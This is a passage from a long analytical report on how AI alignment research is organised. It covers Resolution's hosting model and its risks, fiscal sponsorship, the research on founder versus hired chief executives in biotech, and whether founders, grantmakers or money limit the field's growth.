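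The federated structure let Gillen's team join without settling these disagreements. This is evidence that research leads with strong views will join a host organization, though it is only one case and the team has barely started. The harder test will come when the organization has to divide scarce computing power between a team that relies on automation and one that doubts it.

### The case against

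#### Size

Irving said that organizations generally become more bureaucratic as they grow. When he joined the UK institute, it was slightly less bureaucratic than Google DeepMind, partly because it was small, but it later became somewhat more bureaucratic. He thought it had ended up in a good place after constant effort to simplify its processes. That effort is management work that a ten-person nonprofit needs little of.

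A large organization is also slower to change direction, because more people have to agree and more plans depend on the current direction. Giving directors autonomy reduces this problem, but it also reduces the benefits of size, because directors who are free to ignore one another will have fewer of the conversations that justified the merger.

#### One reputation

Outsiders will judge every team at Resolution partly by what the others do. If one division published work that sped up AI capabilities, it would hurt the reputation of Gillen's team too, since few people who see Resolution's name on a paper will have read his disclaimer. A funder or AI company that lost trust in the management could withdraw support from every agenda at once.

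Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small organization has a 20% chance of collapsing within three years and a large, better-managed one has a 10% chance. If four agendas are in separate small organizations, the average loss is 0.8 of an agenda and the chance of losing all four is 0.16%. Putting them in one large organization cuts the average loss to 0.4 of an agenda but raises the chance of losing all four to 10%.

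The 0.16% figure for the small organizations is too optimistic, because most of them depend on the same funder and could all lose their funding in the same month. Researchers can also take an agenda elsewhere after an organization collapses. Both points weaken the argument for separate organizations but don't refute it.

#### The pull towards uniformity

Resolution chose not to join an AI company partly because it thinks safety research in those companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. Researchers who join with the promise of doing something different tend to get drawn into urgent work. Resolution admits the same could happen to it, and hopes to prevent this by making variety part of its culture from the start and by supporting other independent organizations.

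Irving gave 80,000 Hours three reasons why he wouldn't move everything to a single approach even if time ran short. Extra computing power usually brings diminishing returns within any one area, so it makes sense to keep funding the others. A week before someone trains a superintelligent model, people will probably still disagree about how much time is left, so there may be no clear moment to switch. Staff also work better if they know the organization won't suddenly take away their jobs or resources.

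These are good reasons, but Irving could change his mind, and the directors report to him. He thinks some combination of scalable oversight, personas and learning theory is most likely to work, though he also said that not everyone at Resolution should share that view. Uniformity could come more from selection than from orders, because every team has to value theory enough to want to be there.

### What happened to Timaeus, and to the supply of founders

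Before the merger, researchers ran Timaeus themselves. Its executive director, Jesse Hoogland, led several research projects and also worked on outreach and operations, according to his MATS profile. Murfet had left the University of Melbourne in early 2025 to direct its research. In its founding announcement, Timaeus said it was remote-first and expected to broaden its research agenda over time.

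The merger moved Timaeus's executive director, head of research and two other leaders to Resolution, and other Timaeus researchers joined them. There appears to be no public information on whether Timaeus still exists as a legal entity. In practice, its agenda now continues under Resolution's management, and the field has one fewer separate organization with its own leaders, funders and reputation. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the number of organizations matters in itself.

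Resolution's first two groups already had competent management, one at Timaeus and the other in the UK government. The merger brought their existing agendas together and gave them more money, but it doesn't show that a host can find agendas whose authors would otherwise have had nowhere to pursue them. The agent foundations and philosophy teams are better tests of that.

Resolution acknowledges that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams makes it harder to spend more money on alignment, and that it "may contribute to this shortage" by recruiting the same people. Its advertisement for a philosophy job says that someone able to lead a large, ambiguous area would probably join at a level that pays $451,000. Salaries like this, and those at the large developers, give potential founders a reason to take a job instead. If ten people who could each have founded a group took such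 jobs and four of them ended up leading a research area, the field would have four new agendas instead of ten, though the four might be better equipped.

Resolution also admitted that it might reduce opportunities for people early in their careers, because it didn't plan to hire researchers who need substantial mentoring. Gillen's plan to take on interns and junior researchers later would lessen this effect. The founders want to help smaller organizations through grants, shared software and their influence with funders. They have also asked for ideas on postdoc-like positions for younger researchers with their own agendas.

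### Two lighter arrangements

A research lead can give up part of the management job without joining anything as large as Resolution. One option is fiscal sponsorship, which Apollo used until 2026. The sponsoring charity usually takes a percentage of the grants. Under a common American form, the project is legally part of the sponsor, which employs its staff and runs payroll. Under another, the project has its own legal entity and the sponsor only passes on the grants, which saves the founder less work. In both cases, the founder chooses the agenda, the people and the name.

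The other option is to start a new team inside an existing organization, as Coefficient Giving advises some Project Tailwind applicants to do. The host handles payroll, offices, security and relations with funders, and its leaders decide whether the team continues.

| Task | Independent nonprofit | Fiscal sponsorship | New team inside an organization | Research area at Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
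| Accounts, payroll, legal matters | Founder or operator | Mostly the sponsor | Host | Shared operations team |
| Raising money | Founder | Founder | Host, once it has agreed to the project | Senior leaders |
| Security and computing power | Founder | Founder | Host | Shared, with one system for allocating computing power |
| Hiring researchers | Founder | Founder | Team lead, often with the host's approval | Research director |
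| Supervising researchers | Founder | Founder | Team lead | Research director |
| Choosing the agenda | Founder | Founder | Team lead, within the host's aims | Research director, within Irving's portfolio |

The earlier estimate for a founder with 15 staff shows roughly how much time a fiscal sponsor or a host organization could save. That founder worked 50 hours a week and spent 12 on direct reports, 20 on hiring, money and outside contacts, and 18 on research. Suppose the 20 hours consist of 4 hours of administration, 8 of fundraising and 8 of hiring. A fiscal sponsor might cut administration to 1 hour, leaving 21 hours for research. A host organization might also cut fundraising to 2 hours of arguing for an internal budget, leaving 27. The founder would still spend 12 hours on supervision in either case.

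Fiscal sponsorship therefore suits someone who can already lead a team and raise money but doesn't want to set up a charity. It is a weak substitute for a founder because someone must still do the parts of the job that are hardest to learn. When an existing organization starts a new team, it takes over much more of the founder's job, so the research lead can start work before learning to deal with a board or a funder.

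The weakness of this arrangement is that an existing organization has to agree to host each agenda. A capable research lead may get two people in a year at an organization that hires slowly, when a new nonprofit could have hired six. Hobbhahn complained in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that established groups were turning away capable people. Those groups could have taken on more teams but mostly didn't, perhaps because they lacked money or because their leaders found growth harder than outsiders assumed. Unusual agendas are also hard to place, since a host that works on AI control will more readily take on another control project than a theory of minds that might take ten years to develop.

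Organisations that host several research agendas can now get funding more easily. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to propose bigger plans, and has recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than twice what it gave in the previous four years. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity and adding programmes on the economics of AI. A new team can take up its data and benchmark work more easily than an unusual alignment agenda, though.

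## Scientists and professional chief executives in biotech and deep tech

Biotech investors have argued for decades about who should run a company that grew out of one scientist's work, and investors in deep tech (companies that depend on new science or engineering) have the same argument. In one model, investors hire an experienced manager as chief executive, and the scientist becomes an adviser or chief scientist. In the other, the scientist runs the company and hires managers as it grows. Alignment funders face a similar choice when they like a research agenda but doubt that its author can run an organization.

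### When the investor hires the chief executive

Flagship Pioneering, a Boston group that has launched 118 companies in 25 years, has taken the first model further than most. Its head, Noubar Afeyan, explained how it works in *Noubar Afeyan on the Flagship model for ‘entrepreneuring’*, an interview with Edgecliffe-Johnson (2025).

Flagship starts from speculative "what if" questions rather than existing discoveries. Each year about 15 of the resulting projects become "proto-companies", which get a number instead of a name because that makes them easier to close. Staff try early to find the question that would kill the idea. Six or seven of the 15 usually survive and become companies a year or two later. Flagship employs about 600 people, more than half of them scientists, engineers or doctors. Others specialize in finance, regulation or business development, and support dozens of companies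 at once.

A chief executive may join Flagship before having a company to run. Stéphane Bancel came as a senior partner and then took charge of LS18, Flagship's eighteenth life-science company, which became the vaccine maker Moderna. Others have the title CEO-Partner. Margo Georgiadis took that post after running the genealogy company Ancestry and the toymaker Mattel, according to BioCentury's *Ancestry’s Georgiadis joins Flagship as CEO-partner* (2022). Her new company was still operating in secret at the time. Christopher Austin, who runs Vesalius Therapeutics, was the founding director of a research centre at the US National Institutes of Health, according to the Milken Institute's *Christopher Austin* profile. So a hired chief executive can come from consumer business or be a senior scientist who has already run a large institution.

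Flagship seldom has to push a scientist out of the top job, because its own staff came up with the idea. Ordinary venture capital firms do face that problem. Afeyan told MassBio, the Massachusetts biotech trade association, that they take their science from universities, research institutes and hospitals, then add people and money. The scientist who made the discovery is an obvious candidate for chief executive, and the investors have to decide whether they want that person in the job.

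Third Rock Ventures, another Boston firm, faced this decision with the Harvard chemist Gregory Verdine. His company, Warp Drive Bio, planned to search the genomes of bacteria for new drugs. Verdine recalled in Xconomy's *Harvard’s Verdine Blazing Trail for Scientific Entrepreneurs* (2013) that Third Rock and its equal co-investor would put in money only if he ran the science. His Harvard contract allowed this because it didn't take up all his time. A little over a year later, the company began interviewing candidates for chief executive. Verdine concluded that it was too early, because the whole company still depended on an untested hypothesis, and he took the job himself.

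### Why biotech preferred managers, and why some investors don't

A new drug can take ten years and hundreds of millions of dollars before it earns anything, and a company that designs its main clinical trial badly may not be able to pay for another. Investors therefore want a chief executive who has taken a drug through trials before and knows how to negotiate with regulators and large drug companies. Few professors have this experience, and most would rather keep a tenured job. Patents also make the scientist easier to replace, because the company can keep developing a patented molecule after its inventor returns to the university.

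In Vivo's *Biotech CEOs* reports that biotech founders still don't usually stay in charge as their companies mature, but that exceptions are becoming more common, especially in Europe. One of the best-known exceptions is Josh Boger, who founded Vertex Pharmaceuticals in 1989 and ran it for 20 years. BioSpace's *From Bench to Boardroom, PhD-Wielding Founders Buck Tradition* says scientist-founders are now likely to remain in charge. It attributes this more to better support than to changes in the scientists themselves. Its example is Trevor Martin, co-founder and chief executive of Mammoth Biosciences.

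A scientist who follows this path usually raises a small sum first, often from an accelerator that also offers laboratory space and advice. If the first experiments work, the scientist raises more and hires people who know clinical trials, regulation and dealmaking, but stays chief executive and keeps as many board seats as possible. Priyanka Dutta-Passecker, who co-founded and runs Healiva, told PharmaVoice that a founder has to handle everything from the science to pitching and fundraising. That is close to Lazear's view that entrepreneurs are limited by their weakest skill.

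One argument for founder-led companies is that investors who insist on experience keep choosing from the same small group. In Fierce Biotech's *Founder-led biotech is making space for ideas*, Tony Kulesa, a founder of the biotech accelerator Petri, says talent is spread evenly but opportunity isn't. The article also cites PitchBook figures showing that companies founded by women received 43% of venture investment in healthcare, up from 25% in 2011. Those figures track founders, so they are weak evidence about chief executives.

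Another argument is that a founder with a large stake may be ambitious enough to keep building a very big company where a hired manager would accept a good offer to sell. Axial, in *Founder-led life sciences companies*, wants investors to back more founders whose businesses could become very large. Axial admits that investors tried this in the 1990s and were disappointed, but blames the business models they chose. The founders may also have contributed, and the poor returns alone can't show whether they did.

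### When boards replace founders

One of the first large studies, Thomas Hellmann and Manju Puri's *Venture Capital and the Professionalization of Start-Up Firms* (2002), covered about 170 young technology companies in Silicon Valley. Those with venture capital were more likely to replace a founder with an outside chief executive, and did so sooner. About 40% of the founders who were replaced stayed at the company. Venture capitalists may have caused the changes, or may have picked companies that would soon have needed a new leader anyway.

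In *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003), Wasserman tracked when 202 internet startups replaced their founding chief executives. The risk of replacement rose sharply after a startup finished its first product and after it raised a new round of outside funding. In a talk, STVP's *When Founders Are Replaced* (2024), he noted that founders celebrate both events. Once the product works, the company has to sell it, which takes skills a technical founder may lack. Each funding round also tends to give investors more seats on the board, which chooses the chief executive.

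Eckhardt, Junkunc and Li (2018) studied companies from several industries and found that founders were more likely to remain chief executive when the top managers collectively had more specialized technical knowledge. One possible reason is that an outsider would struggle to lead such a team.

In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, Wasserman (2017) tried to measure what founders give up by staying in control, using surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-science startups from 2005 to 2012. He gave each company one point for control if a founder was still chief executive and another if insiders held most of the board seats. Founders still ran 49% of the companies, but insiders controlled the board in only 21%.

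About half of the companies had answered the survey more than once, so he could compare the same company at different times. In his model, each additional point of control went with a valuation 14.6% lower in those comparisons and 18.0% lower when he included every company. Equivalently, a company with one point less was worth 17.1% or 22.0% more. The link was stronger in companies at least three years old, and he found no clear difference between industries that need a lot of capital and those that don't.

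Comparing a company with itself over time controls for permanent traits, such as its industry, but not for changes that affect value and control together. For example, a startup that makes a breakthrough can become more valuable, attract strong investors and give them board seats in the same year. Wasserman accepted that causation could run in either direction.

His example of the trade-off is Lew Cirne, a technical founder who started Wily Technology in 1997. Over two years, Cirne hired experienced executives, built a team of 50 and gave venture capitalists three of the five board seats. The board then replaced him with Richard Williams, a professional chief executive, and left him with a narrow technical role. Williams led the company to a $375 million sale in 2006. Cirne said he could never have done that, but he regretted the decisions that led to his replacement. He founded his next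 company alone, funded it himself for as long as he could and kept control of the board.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Boards replace founders when a company is in trouble, and also when it is growing faster than the founder can manage. In *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder‐CEOs*, Thompson and Chen (2015) studied 4,172 Danish startups, few of which had venture investors, and found that the worst and best performers were the most likely to change their chief executive. Companies that had replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, but those that survived grew considerably faster.

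Both results could appear even if the new managers had no effect. The companies that failed may already have been in trouble, and those that grew fast may already have been growing quickly.

An example with invented numbers shows how far this can distort a comparison. Of 1,000 companies, 400 are struggling, 400 are steady and 200 are growing fast. If the founder stays, 5% of the struggling companies, 20% of the steady ones and 50% of the fast-growing ones will succeed. In this example, a new chief executive always raises a company's chance of success by 5 percentage points.

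| | Boards act mostly on struggling companies | Boards act mostly on fast-growing companies |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling companies that replace the founder | 30% | 10% |
| Steady companies that replace the founder | 5% | 5% |
| Fast-growing companies that replace the founder | 10% | 30% |
| Success rate under a new chief executive | 17.5% | 35.0% |
| Success rate under the founder | 21.4% | 18.6% |
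| Apparent effect of replacement | −3.9 points | +16.4 points |

The true effect is +5 points in both columns. A researcher who saw only the success rates would conclude that replacement does harm in one case and is more than three times as useful as it really is in the other.

To avoid this trap, a researcher needs companies that replaced their founders for reasons unrelated to performance. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) uses changes in how strictly courts in fourteen states enforced non-compete agreements. Many American companies make executives sign these agreements, which forbid them to join a rival for some time after they leave. Boards replaced more founders where enforcement became looser and fewer where it became stricter, since stricter enforcement made it harder for startups to hire an outside executive.

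Ewens and Marx studied 11,929 venture-backed startups founded between 1995 and 2008. About 15% replaced at least one founder, and almost 40% of those founders seem to have stayed in the company. In a simple comparison, startups that replaced a founder were less likely to go public or reach an attractive sale. But when Ewens and Marx used only the differences in replacement that came from the changes in the law, replacement made success more likely. The effect was larger when the founder had held a top executive job and when the founder left the company altogether.

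In its simplest form, the method is a division:

effect of replacement = change in success rate / change in replacement rate

Suppose that looser enforcement raises the share of companies that replace a founder from 10% to 12%, and the share that succeed from 20% to 21%. The estimated effect of replacing a founder on the chance of success is 1 divided by 2, or 50 percentage points. This estimate applies only to the 2% of companies that replaced a founder because enforcement was looser, not to those that would have replaced or kept the founder either way.

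The division also magnifies errors. Looser non-compete law helps startups hire engineers as well as chief executives. If better engineers accounted for half of that one-point rise in success, the true effect of replacement would be 25 points. Ewens and Marx checked whether the law changes were associated with more companies being floated or sold across a state and found no clear link, though the estimate was imprecise.

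The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, which is very uncertain. In one extra check in the *Internet Appendix of “Founder Replacement and Startup Performance”*, replacement looks 6 percentage points worse in the simple comparison but 42 points better in the estimate based on legal changes, with a plausible range of roughly 11 to 73. In a second check, the figures are 8 points worse and 90 points better, and the range around the 90 extends well beyond 100 points, which is impossible for a probability.

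Annamaria Conti and Stuart Graham reached a similar conclusion using a different method, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (2016). They found that prominent investors, meaning experienced ones with many ties to other financiers, replaced chief executives more often, usually with experienced outsiders, and that the startups' performance improved. Conti and Graham compared similar startups because prominent investors can also choose better companies, but the startups may still have differed in important ways that the comparison missed.

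### What a company loses when a founder goes

Founder deaths offer another way to measure a founder's effect on a company, because they usually have nothing to do with how the company is performing. Becker and Hvide, in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, examined nearly 1,500 founder deaths and found large, lasting damage to growth and profits. Small startups often closed. Larger ones mostly survived but grew much less, and their sales were about 60% lower on average. They thought the loss of the founder's particular qualities caused more of the damage than the disruption of changing leaders. Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2021), in *Founding Teams and Startup Performance*, also found lasting damage after a founding team member died, which hiring replacements did not repair.

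Losing a manager for reasons other than death can also hurt a firm. In *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance*, Wang (2019) studied young British firms near areas where a government policy supported local businesses, which gave managers better opportunities elsewhere. Firms that lost a senior manager performed significantly worse, and seem to have had trouble finding an equally good replacement.

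This looks like the opposite of what Ewens and Marx found because the two groups of founders are different. Death removes founders more or less at random, including excellent ones, when nobody has a successor ready, while a board removes founders it doubts, usually after finding someone it prefers. Most founders may be valuable even if a minority are worth replacing, and Ewens and Marx's estimate comes from that minority.

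The most recent of these studies, Kim and Kim's *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026), used US census records that link workers to their employers, and focused on founders who died prematurely. More employees left after a founder's departure. The effect was stronger in older and larger startups, even though bigger companies have more managers and written procedures to hold them together. It was also stronger among people who had worked alongside the founder for longer. Kim and Kim think the reason is that employees and founders grow used to each other's skills and ways of working.

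### How academics do as founders

In *Different founders, different venture outcomes* (2020), Maria Roche, Annamaria Conti and Frank Rothaermel compared startups founded by academics with those founded by other people. They studied 1,723 American startups in biotechnology and medical devices, founded between 2005 and 2012 by 2,998 people. They counted a startup as academic if at least one founder was a professor or a student at the time, and 39% met that definition.

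Academic startups obtained about as many patents in their first three years as other startups. They were 4 percentage points less likely to attract venture capital, but the difference in the money they raised over five years was too uncertain to draw a conclusion from. By May 2016, 14% of all the startups had gone public or been acquired. Academic startups were 8.2 points less likely to have done so after adjustment for team size, location, year and other factors, and further adjustment for patents and funding reduced the gap only to 7.3 points. The academics therefore seem to have been about as good at inventing, but slower or worse at turning their inventions into businesses that could go public or be acquired.

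Students did no worse than professors. The only academics who closed the gap were the most celebrated professors: Nobel laureates, members of the National Academy of Sciences and people on a list of highly cited researchers. Startups whose professors had published a great deal but lacked these honours did worse than the celebrated professors' startups. Better scientists may be better at choosing projects, and a famous name reassures investors and buyers, who can't easily judge the technology themselves. The data don't separate these two explanations.

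Roche and colleagues recorded who founded each company but not who ran it. A professor may have hired a chief executive on the first day, so the 8-point gap doesn't measure how well scientists perform as chief executives. Academics may also work on earlier-stage science that takes longer to sell, and many of the companies were only four to eight years old when the count ended.

More recent studies have tried to explain why academics differ. Gaskell's *Why It's Hard To Succeed With University Spinouts* describes Harvard Business School research on more than 500 biomedical startups. Those that stayed close to the founder's own research had more trouble raising money and finding buyers, perhaps because the founders were too attached to their technology to change course. By contrast, Gustafsson's *When criticism becomes an asset* reports that 316 research teams in I-Corps, an American government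 programme that sends scientists to talk to potential customers for eight weeks, were unexpectedly good at using negative feedback to improve their plans.

Those teams had joined a programme designed to collect criticism, and in eight weeks they had little time to become attached to a bad idea. Scientists who listen well in a course may still refuse to give up their own molecule five years later.

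Not all academic founders build companies around their own discoveries. A study of 871 academic and 5,002 other startups in Germany, summarized by Babson, found that outcomes varied widely, depending partly on how the academics used their experience. Babson's summary suggests that the way researchers solve problems may matter as much as their findings. *When Do Ventures Founded by Research Oriented Entrepreneurs Outperform* examines the common belief that deep-tech founders produce more extreme outcomes, including rare enormous successes. If that belief is right, average success rates understate what investors gain by backing scientists, because a few companies would provide most of the returns.

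### What carries over to alignment nonprofits

Nearly all of these studies measure success by a valuation, an IPO or a sale, and an alignment nonprofit will never have any of them. It also has no point at which its product is finished. Of Wasserman's two triggers, one shifts attention from one kind of work to another, and the other brings new investors onto the board. The nearest equivalents in a nonprofit are a renewed grant and a jump in staff. Neither gives the funder a vote on who runs the organization, because the founder has usually recruited the board. A funder that wants a different leader can refuse to renew the grant, or renew it only if the leader changes, but either choice puts the whole organization at risk to replace one person.

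Nonprofit founders also have less reason to step aside. *The founder's dilemma* (Wasserman, 2008) describes a choice between being "rich" and being "king", since giving up control often makes the company, and so the founder's shares, worth more. Cirne lost his job, but he had a stake in a company that sold for $375 million. A nonprofit founder who hands over to a better manager gets no such compensation, so one would expect nonprofit founders to hold on too long more often than company founders do.

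In the best-documented alignment cases, Redwood Research and Safe Superintelligence, the top job passed to someone closer to the research. Two cases are too few to show whether that is a good idea, and, as with the startups, the effect of a new leader is hard to separate from other changes. Redwood's research improved after the handover, but Redwood had also shrunk and found a new agenda, so the improvement can't all be attributed to its new leader.

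#### Paying a manager without shares

Startups recruit executives partly by offering them shares. In Wasserman's 2017 survey, executives hired from outside on average held 2.3% of the company and received about $200,000 in pay. At Wily's sale price, 2.3% would have been worth nearly $9 million. Most startups never sell for close to that price, and one study that Ewens and Marx cite found that 75% of venture-backed startups ended up worth nothing. But a small chance of a large sum persuades some people to accept a lower salary.

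Alignment companies, such as Goodfire and now Apollo Research, can offer shares. A nonprofit can't, so it has to offer the equivalent value in salary or recruit without it. Resolution's advertised salary range, which goes up to $930,000 a year, suggests that a well-funded nonprofit can compete, but a ten-person group funded by short-term grants can't.

Shares also make it clear to a hired manager that the owners want a more valuable company. A nonprofit would have to put its expectations in writing instead, and the easiest to specify are staff numbers, papers and money raised. A manager paid to increase those could do well while the research got worse.

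#### Finding a manager who knows the field

The executives who replaced founders in Ewens and Marx's data came from large companies in the same industries. Their most common previous employers were IBM, Oracle, HP and Cisco, which had trained many managers who understood software and computing. Alignment has no comparable pool of experienced managers. The large AI developers come closest to providing one, but their managers are expensive and hard to recruit.

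Flagship could hire someone from Ancestry and Mattel because hundreds of its own staff understood the science. By the same reasoning, an alignment organization with a strong research director and several senior researchers can work with a chief executive from outside the field, while a small group with one research lead probably can't. LawZero, for example, brought in Ramadori from outside the field while Bengio directed the science.

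#### Staff who came for the researcher

Researchers often join an alignment group to work with a particular person. If that person leaves the top job and then the organization, some of those researchers will leave too. Kim and Kim's results suggest that long-serving colleagues are the most likely to go.

Suppose that a new chief executive raises the output of everyone who stays by some percentage, while a share l of the staff leaves with the founder. The organization only breaks even if:

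required gain = l / (1 − l)

If 20% leave, the rest have to produce 25% more to keep total output the same, and if 40% leave, they have to produce 67% more. The Indian textile mills described earlier became 17% more productive with better management. In a research group of 15, a gain of that size would cover the loss of two people but not three. The group could eventually recruit replacements, but it would have lost some of its most experienced members.

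This is worse in California, where many alignment groups work, because the state doesn't enforce most non-compete agreements. A group in Berkeley can hire a manager from another local company, but its researchers can also immediately follow a departing founder to a new organization.

For this reason, the finding that replacing a founder helps more when the founder leaves the company probably doesn't apply to alignment. Even in startups, scientists are more likely than other founders to stay. Ewens and Marx found career histories for about 1,300 replaced founders, and the figures in their appendix imply that about half of those with a doctorate stayed, compared with 37% of the others. The finding is still a warning, because a former chief executive who remains as chief scientist can keep overruling the successor, and in alignment the staff will often take the scientist's side.

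Another reason for care is that a new leader may change the work itself. Haveman and Khaire (2004) note that organizations often change strategy after a founder leaves, partly because successors tend to come from outside. A change of strategy may lead a company to a better market, but it may lead a research group to drop the agenda its funder paid for, with no sales figures by which to judge whether the new one is better.

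#### What alignment funders could borrow

Verdine's reason for not hiring a chief executive applies almost unchanged to alignment research. While the agenda is still an untested hypothesis, most of the important decisions are about research, and there is little to manage. Redwood's early mistake of hiring before it knew what it wanted to study also supports having the researcher test the agenda with a few people first, then looking for a chief executive if the work is going to grow.

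Under his original terms, Verdine could direct the company's science and keep his professorship because somebody else was expected to run the company. Some professors with good alignment ideas will never leave a tenured job to found a nonprofit, but might direct its research part-time on similar terms. Such arrangements would raise the number of agendas in the field without requiring anyone to have both research vision and management ability. They do rely on an operator who accepts responsibility for an organization whose most important person is there two days a week.

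Flagship's way of starting companies resembles active grantmaking, since both begin with a gap and look for a leader afterwards. But Flagship's own scientists test an idea for a year or two, and drop more than half of the proto-companies, before anyone has built a career on it. A grantmaker who recruits a founder for an untested idea skips that stage, and the founder has usually left a job by the time the idea fails. To copy Flagship, an alignment funder would have to employ its own researchers and let them close their projects, which would mean competing for researchers with the organizations it already funds.

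## Do founders and managers limit the field's growth?

Operators, coaches, host organizations and hired chief executives help the field get more research from a limited number of founders. Their help is worthwhile only if founders or managers are what the field lacks, and many people who know the field well think it lacks something else.

### How to tell what is holding the field back

The test for a binding constraint is whether one more unit of an input, with everything else unchanged, would produce more good research.

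Take an invented year in which funders have enough money to start 100 alignment organizations. There are ten grantmakers, and each has time to investigate four proposals, which makes 40. Only 15 good founding teams come forward. If none of these inputs can replace another:

new organizations = min(100, 40, 15) = 15

A sixteenth team would produce a sixteenth organization, while more money or another grantmaker would produce nothing. Founders are the binding constraint.

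The answer changes if grantmakers can find founders as well as judge them, as Muehlhauser argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Let s be the number of good teams that a grantmaker finds in a year of searching and that would not otherwise have come forward. The funder gets the most organizations by moving grantmakers from investigating to searching until those who are left can only just investigate every team. With G grantmakers and T teams that come forward unprompted:

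new organizations = 4(T + sG) / (4 + s)

| Teams found per year of searching (s) | New organizations | Gain from one more founding team | Gain from one more grantmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 17.3 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 23.3 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

The second row uses Snodin's rough estimate that five staff could launch two projects a year. Once searching works at all, founders and grantmakers both limit growth, and an extra grantmaker is worth s times as much as an extra team. So Kidd can be right that the field needs founders while Muehlhauser is right that it needs grantmakers. How much each matters depends on s, which no funder has published.

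More money adds nothing in any row. In practice, money can buy some of the other inputs, for instance by paying people while they look for a project, but that takes time.

The model also counts organizations, but the test is about research. An existing organization with a good manager to spare could use the money without a new founder.

### Money

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its global catastrophic risk teams have made more than half of their grants above $20 million since the start of 2026.

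Coefficient Giving's commitments rose by 109% in 2025, while McAleese's fitted growth rate for technical staff was 21% a year. Funding seems to have been growing much faster than the field could use it to add staff, although the comparison is rough. A grant made in 2025 may pay for staff hired in 2027, and Coefficient Giving also encourages its strongest grantees to spend more on computing power and salaries, which can improve research without adding staff.

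A shortage of money can still hold back particular groups. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the 2026 review of hiring needs, points out that Coefficient Giving doesn't fund some categories of work. Founders in those categories have to raise everything from smaller funders, so money may well be their binding constraint, even in a year when the largest funder can't spend all it has.

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 could change this. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, a commitment worth $112 billion at the offer price. If they gave 1% of that sum to AI safety each year, they would give about $1.1 billion annually, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public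 benefit fund and matches its employees' gifts of stock.

Little of this money can arrive quickly because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Pollard found that charities for the global poor and for animals were also preparing for the windfall. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, said that spending philanthropic money is hard and doesn't happen automatically.

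If even a small part of the money reaches alignment research, the shortage of founders and grantmakers will limit the field more than it does now. The money could also help founders whom Coefficient Giving turns down, since new donors may have different tastes. But a group that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous behaviour might reasonably hesitate to depend on Anthropic's shareholders for funding.

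Expected money can also do harm before it arrives. An organization that hires people on the basis of a pledge has to lay them off if the donor's shares lose value or the donor chooses another cause. The collapse of FTX in 2022 left the field with funding promises that nobody could keep.

### Grantmakers

Muehlhauser thinks the money is already available but there are too few people to direct it. He expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million. He wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that if his team hired one person fewer, those millions would usually go unspent for another year. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, has estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers.

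#### Scott Alexander's objection

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has served as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, replied that he could immediately name five organizations able to absorb another $10 million each: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The fund moves millions of dollars to groups like these after its temporary staff have looked into them for a month or two. He argued that if these quick decisions are good, Coefficient Giving could make them too, and if they are bad, the fund should stop making them. He couldn't see how Coefficient Giving could be desperate for grantmakers while well-known organizations still lacked money.

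Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good organization might still have a gap in its budget:

- It wants other funders besides Coefficient Giving, and their money is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but less than Coefficient Giving requires.
- It has only recently become able to spend more, and the staff can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months.
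- It is waiting in the queue for a renewal or a larger grant.

The last two are shortages of grantmaking time. The first is a shortage of other people's money, and the second is that Coefficient Giving thinks it has better uses for the money. None is a shortage of founders, which is unsurprising because Alexander had asked about organizations that already exist. Another reader, Julia Wise, added that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of his five, most within the past year, though perhaps not at the level he had in mind.

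Alexander's objection is a strong reply to the claim that large sums must sit idle. A funder that only wanted to spend the money could renew grants faster and accept more mistakes. Hazell thought AI safety funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year earlier. But Muehlhauser expected his new staff to spend most of their time on planning and on finding founders for missing projects, and as far as he knew, the Survival and Flourishing Fund did almost none of that.

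#### Twenty-eight workers for each grantmaker

Marcus Abramovitch questioned the shortage by estimating grantmakers' workload. He extended McAleese's 2025 estimate to about 1,400 people working on AI safety in May 2026, assumed 50 full-time grantmakers, and got 28 workers for each of them. At about ten people per organization, each grantmaker would handle fewer than three organizations. Many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and need no grants, and he thought a renewal for a group like Redwood Research should take little work.

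A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posts as cb replied that 1,400 was probably too low. More importantly, cb thought the comparison should be with people who *could* work on AI safety if someone funded them. Staff also help existing grantees beyond approving their budgets. One of cb's colleagues had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a shortlist of urgent security problems, and Heron had set up new programmes to address them.

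Abramovitch wasn't convinced. He argued that the ratio of grantmakers to workers must matter, because if there were one grantmaker for every worker, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do something else. He also thought that a large amount of unspent money might be a reason for grantmakers to take jobs in the organizations they fund.

His ratio is an average, but the test is what one more grantmaker would add. A funder with three grantees per grantmaker might still find an excellent new founder by hiring another grantmaker. But the ratio makes it hard to believe that reading applications and renewing grants takes up all of the grantmakers' time. Muehlhauser's claim therefore depends largely on the search for founders, and there is little public evidence that the search works.

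#### Which shortage the funders see

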